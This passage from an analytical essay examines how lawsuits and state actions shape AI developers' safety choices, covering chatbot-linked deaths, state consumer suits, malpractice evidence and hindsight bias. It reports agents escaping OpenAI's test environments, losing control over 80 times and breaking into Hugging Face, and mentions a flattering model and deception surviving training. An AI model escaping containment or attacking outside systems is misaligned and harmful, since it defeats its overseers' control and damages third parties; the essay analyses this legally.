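A second allegation avoids that problem because it concerns what OpenAI did after the launch. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. The lawyers argue that a safer design was available, since ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted books. Their own figures complicate the argument, because the last photograph Adam uploaded, the clearest warning, scored 0% for self-harm risk. To recognize the risk, the system would have had to judge the photograph together with months of earlier messages.

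The Raines are suing for negligence, product liability (defective design and missing warnings), unfair competition and wrongful death. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, whose terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also argued that Adam's suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

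The misuse argument looks weaker than the argument about other causes. Teenagers' use of ChatGPT was easy to foresee, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Adam's age. A jury will find it harder to decide how much the chatbot contributed to the death of someone who was already at risk.

OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the family sued and introduced them about a month later. The controls let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

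More families sued in November 2025, and their lawyers asked for one judge to handle all the California cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request in February and joined twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge was appointed. Meanwhile, neither side could file motions over discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence. The Raines' case, the oldest of the twelve, therefore had to wait for the newer ones.

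Coordination may still help the plaintiffs in the long run. The original petition covered eight cases about the same version of ChatGPT, so the families can share the work of finding out how OpenAI tested it. A single launch decision can also expose a company to many claims at once, which raises the expected cost of a careless launch.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the families, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the boy, Mathias Habib, was from Lebanon. The article reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o two and a half years earlier and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any ruling will come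 too late to affect how it runs that model.

### Victims who did not use the chatbot

Adam Raine was OpenAI's customer, but other suits concern people who had no dealings with the company. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes two suits over the deaths. Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and its case is one of the twelve. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that his mother was spying on him. It also alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o.

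OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. He refused on 13 April 2026, 23 months after the launch. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes this as clearing the way for the case to proceed. Seeborg decided only that both cases could run at the same time, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

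On the failure-to-warn claims, Seeborg noted that OpenAI's knowledge of the danger to Soelberg might differ from its knowledge of the danger to his mother. Evidence that OpenAI knew its model could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts might not prove that it should have foreseen a killing. Claims by third parties may therefore be harder to win than claims by users, even though third parties had no chance to avoid the product.

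In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. The family of one victim sued OpenAI in 2026, about two years after the launch of GPT-4o, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare and that the company failed to recognise the danger in his messages. OpenAI has replied that the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage violence. If that is right, the family cannot point to an obvious malfunction and would have to persuade a court that OpenAI should have noticed a pattern across many ordinary-looking questions.

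In another case, OpenAI noticed the danger and banned the user's account in 2025. It did not tell the police about the account before the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Within weeks, after newspapers reported this and Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, the company promised to report more threats to the police. British Columbia did not sue until that September.

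### States turn to consumer protection

State attorneys general can sue without representing a particular victim. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company exposed children to harm and misled the public about its app's safety. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors before either suit was filed, so neither can have caused that change, though the prospect of state action may have contributed.

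In June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona and seven states with Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia).

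Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when it knew they were harmful. As evidence, they cite a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for the app, and a rush from one model to the next with too little testing. Iowa adds a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Prosecutors called the company's conduct a "reckless pursuit of profit", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

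Consumer-protection law gives the states an easier case to prove than the families have. A state does not need to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death if it can show that OpenAI misled customers about the risk. But OpenAI could comply by promising less instead of testing more, which is also a drawback of the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in 2026 for misleading the public about children's safety. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. That month Meta also settled litigation that 42 attorneys general had begun in 2023, in a deal worth up to $18 billion.

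Sums like these could affect a decision to launch. The company in the first section's example would delay its release if its expected costs from launching rose by another $0.4 billion. A 42% chance of an award as large as New Mexico's would add that much, if delaying would avoid the award. Nine states were suing OpenAI by mid-October. But New Mexico's case against Meta concerned products that had been on the market for many years and had a long record of internal research on their effects.

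Besides money, the eight states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some of their demands would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would work much like regulation, and a judge may hesitate to grant it in a case about misleading consumers. The judge would also need a test for alignment, and experts have not agreed on one.

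OpenAI responded that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August and said it wanted rules for all AI companies instead of just one.

### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California's suit concerns models that OpenAI had not released, including those behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. That was faster than the suits over GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

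The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. In the weeks before an attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

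The complaint faults OpenAI for removing safeguards from experimental models when it includes them in released ones. A company may have good reason to do this, since testers can't measure how well a model can carry out an attack if it refuses to try. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI ran these tests without secure barriers and close monitoring, which models without safeguards need more than others do.

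California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict control. California also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. These claims could cover harm that negligence law may miss. In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would face the usual obstacles to recovering purely financial losses, and the many organisations that now spend more on defending their computers would find it even harder to sue. California argues that these organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is in effect an argument about externalities.

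Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 as a basis for making Johnson & Johnson pay for the opioid crisis. California's courts have been more receptive, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of former lead paint manufacturers that had promoted their paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. California will also need to show that there is still a nuisance to fix. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring in August. If those measures work, OpenAI can argue that the nuisance has ended. California alleges in its complaint that the danger continues and that OpenAI's agents have carried out similar attacks.

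The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court could instead count individual marketing messages, as a California trial judge did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in that case in 2022. To reach the $0.4 billion in the example above, California would need 160,000 violations, which is plausible if the court counts each misleading message to a customer but impossible if it counts incidents.

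California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. In principle, this removes the financial reason for taking the risk, but a court would have to work out how much profit came from badly secured tests of models that were not yet on sale. The most important remedy may therefore be an order governing how OpenAI runs its experiments, if the judge is willing to supervise compliance.

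OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. His first point is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's own security was inadequate, or that the company misled people about it.

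### Which changes followed the lawsuits?

Developers have changed their products after lawsuits, but also after bad publicity, government inquiries and accidents. The dates help to separate these causes.

| Date | Change | Lawsuits over the problem by then | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide prevention notices and promises a stricter model for minors | Garcia, the same day | Press coverage of Setzer's death |
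| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering | None | Complaints from users |
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI announces and introduces parental controls | Raine, the same day as the announcement | Press coverage; a warning from 44 attorneys general; a federal inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Garcia and several others | The same federal inquiry; a Senate bill; press coverage |
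| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to report more threats to the police | None over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Press coverage; Canadian ministers |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Many private suits, and Florida's | Investigations by other states |
| August 2026 | OpenAI tightens security around its experiments | None by California | The break-in itself |

The strongest evidence that lawsuits led to changes is that two companies each announced one on the day a suit was filed. Neither company could have designed its new features in a day, so the suits probably affected the timing of the changes more than their content. But both companies may have begun the work because they expected to be sued.

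Character Technologies attributed its ban on open-ended chats for minors to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. A company being sued has a reason not to credit its opponent, so this explanation is weak evidence that the suits played no part. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. California gives companies less protection, because its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs may use such improvements in strict product liability cases. A developer facing the Raines' claims might therefore worry about how a jury would see a new safeguard, but OpenAI still introduced one.

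Press coverage and lawsuits are also hard to separate. Journalists got long extracts from Adam's conversations from the Raines' complaint, and much of the coverage in August 2025 was about the suit. His father and Garcia testified to the US Senate the next month. In October California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users and lets people injured by violations sue. The suits helped create the political pressure that the table lists separately.

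The three rows without a relevant lawsuit show that developers can act quickly for other reasons. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users could see the problem. It tightened its research security within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, before California announced its investigation. Fear of being sued may have mattered in both cases, since liability is supposed to influence companies before anyone files a claim. But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to fix a product that annoyed its users and a research system that its own models could compromise.

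Most of the changes cost developers little compared with postponing a model. Parental controls and crisis notices leave the product on sale, and only Character.AI's ban excluded a whole group of users. None of these suits has been shown to have delayed a launch. The closest candidate is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month California announced its investigation, but OpenAI had several other reasons to wait.

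### What the lawsuits made public

The complaints have made public detailed conversations that only the user and the company could see before. The Raines found their son's messages when they searched his devices after his death, and Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project point out that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. Other families may never search their relative's devices, or may not be able to unlock them.

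The suits have revealed less about how developers weigh safety against revenue. The Raines' complaint takes the allegation of a one-week safety review from earlier news reports, and much of its other evidence from former employees' public statements and OpenAI's own publications. The Raines' lawyers usefully put this evidence together, including the two sets of test scores for GPT-4o. But they filed before discovery, so they did not yet have the internal messages that might show why Altman chose 13 May and what his staff told him about the risk. Such records can come out in court, as many of OpenAI's internal messages did in *Musk v. Altman*, a dispute over the company's charitable mission.

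Settlements can keep this kind of evidence private. Garcia's case settled before a trial, where Character Technologies and Google would have had to explain their decisions in public. Settling may be the right choice for a grieving family, but it leaves other developers and regulators with less to learn from.

During California's investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the California Department of Justice. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't check that without details, which the complaint alleges OpenAI refused to provide.

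California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In discovery, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records and can question employees under oath. Those records could show whether anyone at OpenAI proposed stronger containment before July, what it would have cost, and who decided against it.

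## The costs, delays and errors of litigation

Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful only if careless companies expect to pay more than careful ones. That difference shrinks when a court holds a careful company liable (a false positive) or a careless company escapes liability (a false negative), perhaps because nobody sues. No jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot developer was careful enough, so the evidence about errors and costs comes from older fields such as surgery, cars and vaccines.

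### How mistakes weaken deterrence

One might expect the two errors to cancel out, since false negatives make companies pay too little and false positives make them pay too much. But both reduce the reward for being careful. Suppose a careless launch has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and $350 million of precautions would halve that chance. The precautions would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so a reasonable company would take them. What the company saves in damages depends on the courts:

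| Courts' errors | Careless company expects to pay | Careful company expects to pay | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0bn | $0 | $1.0bn |
| 60% of careless companies escape | $0.4bn | $0 | $0.4bn |
| 60% of careless companies escape and courts hold 20% of careful ones liable | $0.4bn | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |

With false negatives alone, the precautions still save the company slightly more than they cost. Adding the false positives makes them a bad investment.

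The table assumes that the company knows what a court will count as careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a company that does not know. It chooses a level of risk x, and expects to gain

B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

where B is its benefit from taking the risk, L is the expected harm to others, and F is the chance that a court will later decide the risk was too high. A company that takes less risk reduces L, but it gets only part of that saving, because it would not always have had to pay. This leads to too little care. Taking less risk also reduces F, and so improves the company's chance of leaving victims with the whole loss. That second incentive can lead to too much care.

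Either can outweigh the other. In the next table, a developer chooses between four, six and eight weeks of testing. The percentages are hypothetical probabilities that a court would hold the developer liable if harm occurred.

| Testing | Cost of extra testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost if courts usually require about six weeks | Company's cost if courts are erratic |
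|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $0 | $300m | $300m | $300m (100%) | $120m (40%) |
| 6 weeks | $80m | $200m | $280m | $180m (50%) | $140m (30%) |
| 8 weeks | $160m | $150m | $310m | $168m (5%) | $190m (20%) |

Suppose six weeks of testing is best for society. A company that expects courts to require about six weeks, but isn't sure, tests for eight to be safe. If courts are so erratic that more testing barely changes the odds of being held liable, the company stops at four. Companies will probably test too little for harms that are hard to trace to a model, because testing has little effect on whether anyone sues. They are more likely to test too much where the victim is a known user with a saved conversation.

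Economists often suggest raising damages to make up for the careless companies that escape liability. If only half of careless companies pay, the court would double the damages. Calfee and Craswell show that this formula works when a company pays only for the harm beyond what a careful company would have caused. When a negligent company pays for all the harm, as courts often order after accidents, the right multiplier is smaller and can be less than one.

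The first section's base case shows how quickly false negatives add up. That company would delay its launch only if q, the chance that harm leads to paid liability, reached 0.38. Roughly,

q = share of the loss that victims sue over × chance that they win or settle × share of the award that they collect

For q to reach 0.38, each of the three rates would have to be about 72% if they were equal. If victims sued over only 30% of the loss, q could not exceed 0.30, even if the courts were perfect and the company always paid.

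Delay further raises the q needed to make the company wait. If damages fall due five years after the harm and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, each dollar of damages costs it only 62 cents in today's terms. The required q then rises from 0.38 to 0.61, unless the court adds enough interest to offset the delay.

### What malpractice records show

The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare hospital records with lawsuits. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers examined the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and judged that negligence had injured 280 of them. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation Between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, matched these records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Only eight of the 280 had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole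 state, the sample implies that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed one.

The statewide ratio of one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries looks better than it is, because many of the claims it counts came from patients who, in the reviewers' judgment, had not been negligently injured. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, notes that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the sample's 51 claims, and negligent injury in only nine.

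A larger study of claims gives a more favourable picture of the people who sue. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), doctors reviewed a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. They spent about an hour and a half on each file and decided whether the patient had an injury and whether a medical error had caused it. They found no injury in 3% of the claims and no error in another 37%. The results may differ partly because these doctors had the insurers' full files, while the Harvard reviewers relied on hospital records.

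| | Injury caused by error | Injury without error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Share paid | 73% | 28% |
| Average payment, if paid | $521,560 | $313,205 |
| Share of trials the patient won | 43% | 9% |

Multiplying the share of claims paid by the average payment gives about $383,000 per claim with an error and $88,000 per claim without one. Insurers and courts therefore distinguished between good and bad claims, but they failed to pay good ones more often than they paid bad ones. The trial figures may make juries look harder on injured patients than they are, since insurers have a strong incentive to settle the clearest cases.

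The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, and Studdert and colleagues think this probably made them overestimate how many claims involved no error. Error is also not quite the same as negligence, although even experts find the difference hard to explain.

The average claim took five years from injury to resolution, and a third took at least six. Legal and administrative expenses came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. In total, the claims cost about $449 million, of which patients kept roughly $245 million after paying their lawyers. Eliminating frivolous suits would save little, because most of the total went on disputing and paying for injuries caused by doctors' mistakes, and claims without errors accounted for at most 16%.

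Combining the two studies gives a rough q for medicine. If 1.5% of negligently injured patients sue and 73% of those are paid, about 1% of negligent injuries lead to compensation. Using the statewide ratio of 7.6 to one instead gives just under 10%, still far below 38%. A brief illness and a death count equally in these figures, but patients with serious injuries are more likely to sue, so doctors and their insurers probably pay for a larger share of the total loss than these percentages suggest.

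Newer data do not suggest that the gap has closed. *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims Among US Physicians by Specialty* (Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) found that paid claims per doctor fell by 56% between the mid-1990s and 2009–2014. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) found at least one preventable injury in about 7% of admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. "Preventable" is a looser test than "negligent", so that rate is not directly comparable with the one for New York.

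Courts might do better with some AI cases than with medical malpractice, because a chatbot user has a complete written record of what happened, while a patient under anaesthetic cannot see what the surgeon does. State attorneys general can also sue without waiting for victims to do so. People who lose heavily in a catastrophe will almost certainly look for a company to sue, so a low filing rate is mainly a problem for smaller, more scattered harms.

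Other features of AI make mistakes more likely. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud may not know that a model was involved, whereas patients know which hospital treated them. Lawyers also have little financial reason to take small claims. A lawyer who takes 35% of a $50,000 award earns $17,500, which would cover little of the cost of hiring experts on frontier models.

Even in medicine, experts often disagree about whether an error occurred. When second reviewers checked a tenth of the files, their agreement with the first reviewers scored 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For missed or delayed diagnoses, it was only 0.42. Many AI cases resemble missed diagnoses because they depend on what a developer should have noticed in its tests or a user's messages.

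Some legal scholars fear that trials over AI will become expensive arguments about obscure engineering. Ramakrishnan thinks the fear is exaggerated, because a court can judge a developer by its testing policies, its decision to release and the model's accident rate, just as it can judge a driver without explaining how her brain works. He does worry that errors and legal costs could discourage useful releases even under negligence law, and suggests that judges might have to dismiss many weak claims early to reduce false positives. But in medical malpractice, Studdert and colleagues found it hard to tell good claims from bad by the kind of patient, injury or treatment. They also suspect that patients' lawyers often learn what happened only after litigation starts, so judges who dismiss cases before then will dismiss some good ones.

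### Is product liability worth its cost?

The American tort system cost $529 billion in 2022, or about 2.1% of gross domestic product, according to a widely quoted estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. The Chamber lobbies for businesses, which are often defendants. The total includes car accidents and counts compensation as a cost, although compensation only moves a loss from the victim to someone else. Overhead is a better measure of waste. In an earlier report, Brattle calculated that claimants received 53% of the money in 2020. If the share was the same in 2022, about $250 billion went to lawyers, insurers and other expenses.

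Whether society gets enough in return is the subject of Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They assume that courts apply the law correctly, and still doubt that it is worthwhile for many widely sold products. Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies already have reasons to make products safe, because customers abandon dangerous products and regulators punish the companies that sell them. Only the safety that liability adds to this counts in its favour.
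2. For widely sold products, it adds little.
3. Liability raises prices, which can usefully warn customers about risk. But legal costs push prices too high and put people off products worth buying.
4. Liability compensates victims, but many have insurance already. About half of the money is for pain and suffering, which people generally choose not to insure.
5. For each dollar a victim receives, the two sides and their insurers spend about another dollar on legal and administrative costs.

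The second premise rests mainly on studies of three industries. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold between 1976 and 1986, while the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before. A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability. Lawsuits over the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from about two a year to 217 within a decade, and the vaccine did not get safer. Its price rose twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

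This is weak evidence for a broad claim. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that other researchers call such studies only suggestive, because regulation and other influences on safety may have changed over the same years. The studies also measure what happened when liability increased, not what would happen without it. An aircraft maker that already feared lawsuits in 1976 might have been less careful with no liability.

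Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that the evidence does not justify such a sweeping conclusion. They also object to judging the law only by its costs and benefits. They argue that product liability lets an injured person hold the company that wronged her to account, which a payment from her own insurer cannot do. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation. People who disagree about whether it should count will disagree about product liability even if they accept all the same figures.

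For AI, the first premise matters most, and it holds for some harms better than others. OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users complained, without any lawsuit. But few rules govern how developers test frontier models, so liability is needed more for AI than for aircraft or medicines. The many people who use chatbots free of charge get no warning from prices. Customers also put much less pressure on a company over harm to strangers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are not customers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes. Hugging Face was in a similar position when OpenAI's agents broke in. A sceptic about lawsuits by chatbot users can therefore consistently support lawsuits by outsiders.

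### How well do juries weigh risks?

A jury judges a precaution after an accident, when the accident seems more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this hindsight bias in a 1995 experiment. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told them to approve it if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% approved it. Other participants received the same facts about the risk, but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In this group, 57% found the city negligent.

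Judges are susceptible to hindsight bias too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich told 167 federal magistrate judges how an appeal had ended, then asked which outcome had been the most likely. The judges tended to choose whichever outcome they had been told.

Hindsight bias makes negligence law more like strict liability, because even careful companies lose. It also affects new products. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a new product may be safer overall and still bring new kinds of risk. If courts judge new risks more harshly than familiar ones, companies have less reason to replace a dangerous old product. In a case about one patient whom a medical chatbot misled, the jury does not hear from the patients the chatbot sent to hospital in time.

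The best-known example of a company weighing lives against money is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. In a 1973 memo to the federal road safety agency, Ford argued against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The changes would have cost $11 a vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. Ford put the benefits at $49.5 million, including 180 deaths avoided, valued at the agency's figure of $200,000 each. The memo did not deal with rear-end crashes or estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, although many accounts claim that Ford used it to calculate that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

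In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978 to a teenager severely burned in a Pinto fire. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. The evidence against Ford included its own crash tests and estimates that a set of improvements would have cost $15.30 a car. Ford eventually recalled about 1.5 million vehicles, so fixing them all at the factory would have cost roughly $23 million. Regulators had by then counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. If the changes had prevented all of them, they would have cost about $850,000 per life saved.

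Ford's decision not to make the changes was right if a life is valued at $200,000, but wrong at the value American regulators now use, which is roughly $2 million in the money of the time. The jury's finding against Ford was therefore defensible even on cost-benefit grounds. Its $125 million award is harder to defend. The appeal that upheld a smaller award did not end until 1981, nine years after the crash.

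It is also unclear whether the verdict made cars safer. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study by John Graham, who concluded that Ford redesigned the tank because of bad publicity and pressure from regulators. Graham studied five car defects and found that liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of them, but he allowed that it may have made some changes happen sooner. Ford announced the Pinto recall four months after the *Grimshaw* verdict, when regulators were also close to ordering one.

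In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for analysing risks. He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults written descriptions of fatal accidents. In some, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save, and had decided not to make the improvement. Participants were more inclined to punish that company than one that had done no such analysis. They also made larger awards when the company had placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful. The larger number may have given them a higher starting point for deciding what would hurt the company.

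The participants read short summaries, heard no lawyers and decided without deliberating, so real juries may behave differently. The study reappeared in a 2002 book on punitive damages that Exxon had helped to pay for, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that body of research because of Exxon's funding. The jurors' reaction also has some rational basis, because a company that has counted the expected deaths cannot say that it did not know about them.

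A developer's best protection against hindsight bias is a written risk estimate from before the launch, because it shows how small the risk looked at the time. But if the estimate also compares the risk with the revenue lost by delaying the launch, it may anger a jury more than any other document.

### Does liability discourage research into risks?

Ramakrishnan extends this concern from written comparisons to safety research in general. A company that tests its product for dangers creates evidence that the product can cause harm, which victims can use to prove causation, and evidence that the company knew, which they can use to seek punitive damages. Test records can also show that the company took reasonable care, but a company may still decide that not testing carries less legal risk. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers recognise this pattern from litigation over toxic chemicals.

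He considers this temptation a greater danger for AI. Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products or report hazards, which counteracts it. AI developers face much weaker requirements. They also employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so outsiders have trouble doing the research in their place.

The Raines' case shows how disclosure can hurt a developer, because some of the family's best evidence comes from test results that OpenAI published. But fear of liability did not stop OpenAI from running those tests or publishing the results. Fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI had published only about a third of the losses of control it later admitted to California, though many of the unpublished ones may have been minor. Nobody has measured how much safety research developers avoid for legal reasons.

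The effect probably depends on when a company would get the results. Before a launch, it can often fix a flaw cheaply and use the test to show that it took care. After a launch, or when a fix would be expensive, bad results create a legal risk that the company can't easily reduce. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage research into problems that a developer doesn't expect to solve, and the public most needs the results of that research. One such problem would be a tendency to deceive that survives every known training method.

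Switching to strict liability would not remove the problem. Juries would still award more against a company that knew of a danger, and proof that a model caused the harm would become more costly to the developer, because it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a risky model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may prove that an attacker used it. If it lets anyone download the model, there will be no such logs. Both forms of liability therefore favor the downloadable release in this respect, even though it is riskier, but under negligence law a jury may find the choice itself careless.

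Lawsuits also expose information. Lawyers who have to prove fault search for internal warnings, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls. He also cites studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. But discovery can only produce existing records, so it can reveal that a developer ignored its safety team, but not what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

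One possible remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some claims if it follows an approved safety programme. Ball's certification scheme is an example. American law already reduces the liability of companies with "effective" compliance programmes in areas from environmental law to employment discrimination. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and argues that many may be largely for show. A safe harbour for AI would be more useful if it depended on the results of independent tests, since a company can write a policy without learning anything about its model.

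Legislators could also keep safety research out of court. Since 2005, federal law has generally prevented patients from using in lawsuits the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, so that staff can report mistakes more freely. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to investigate safety problems. But it would take away some of the victims' best evidence, and a developer might try to label ordinary business records as safety research. The rule would have to protect the analysis while leaving the underlying facts open to discovery, as the hospital rule tries to do.

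Ramakrishnan suggests penalties for failing to investigate harm. A developer that lost a lawsuit to a victim would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable. Developers would then face a penalty for skipping a test that might reveal harm, as well as the risk of running it.

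These penalties apply only after a victim wins, and a victim is less likely to win against a company that never looked for the danger. Ramakrishnan doubts that the penalties could fully offset the incentive to avoid looking. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

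## Harm too large to pay for, and the role of insurers

Even a court that never made a mistake could not collect more than a company has. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages that a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. He would lose everything whether he owed $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger debt deters him no more than the smaller one. He may therefore take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and take too little care while doing it.

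### The calculation with limited assets

The company in the first section could spend $2 billion on a delay that would cut the chance of a $500 billion harm by one percentage point. The earlier figures assumed that it could pay the full $500 billion. If claimants can collect only $130 billion, the company expects to save only 1% × ($130 billion + $10 billion), or $1.4 billion, by waiting, even if liability is certain (q = 1). That is less than the $2 billion the delay would cost, so the company ships without waiting.

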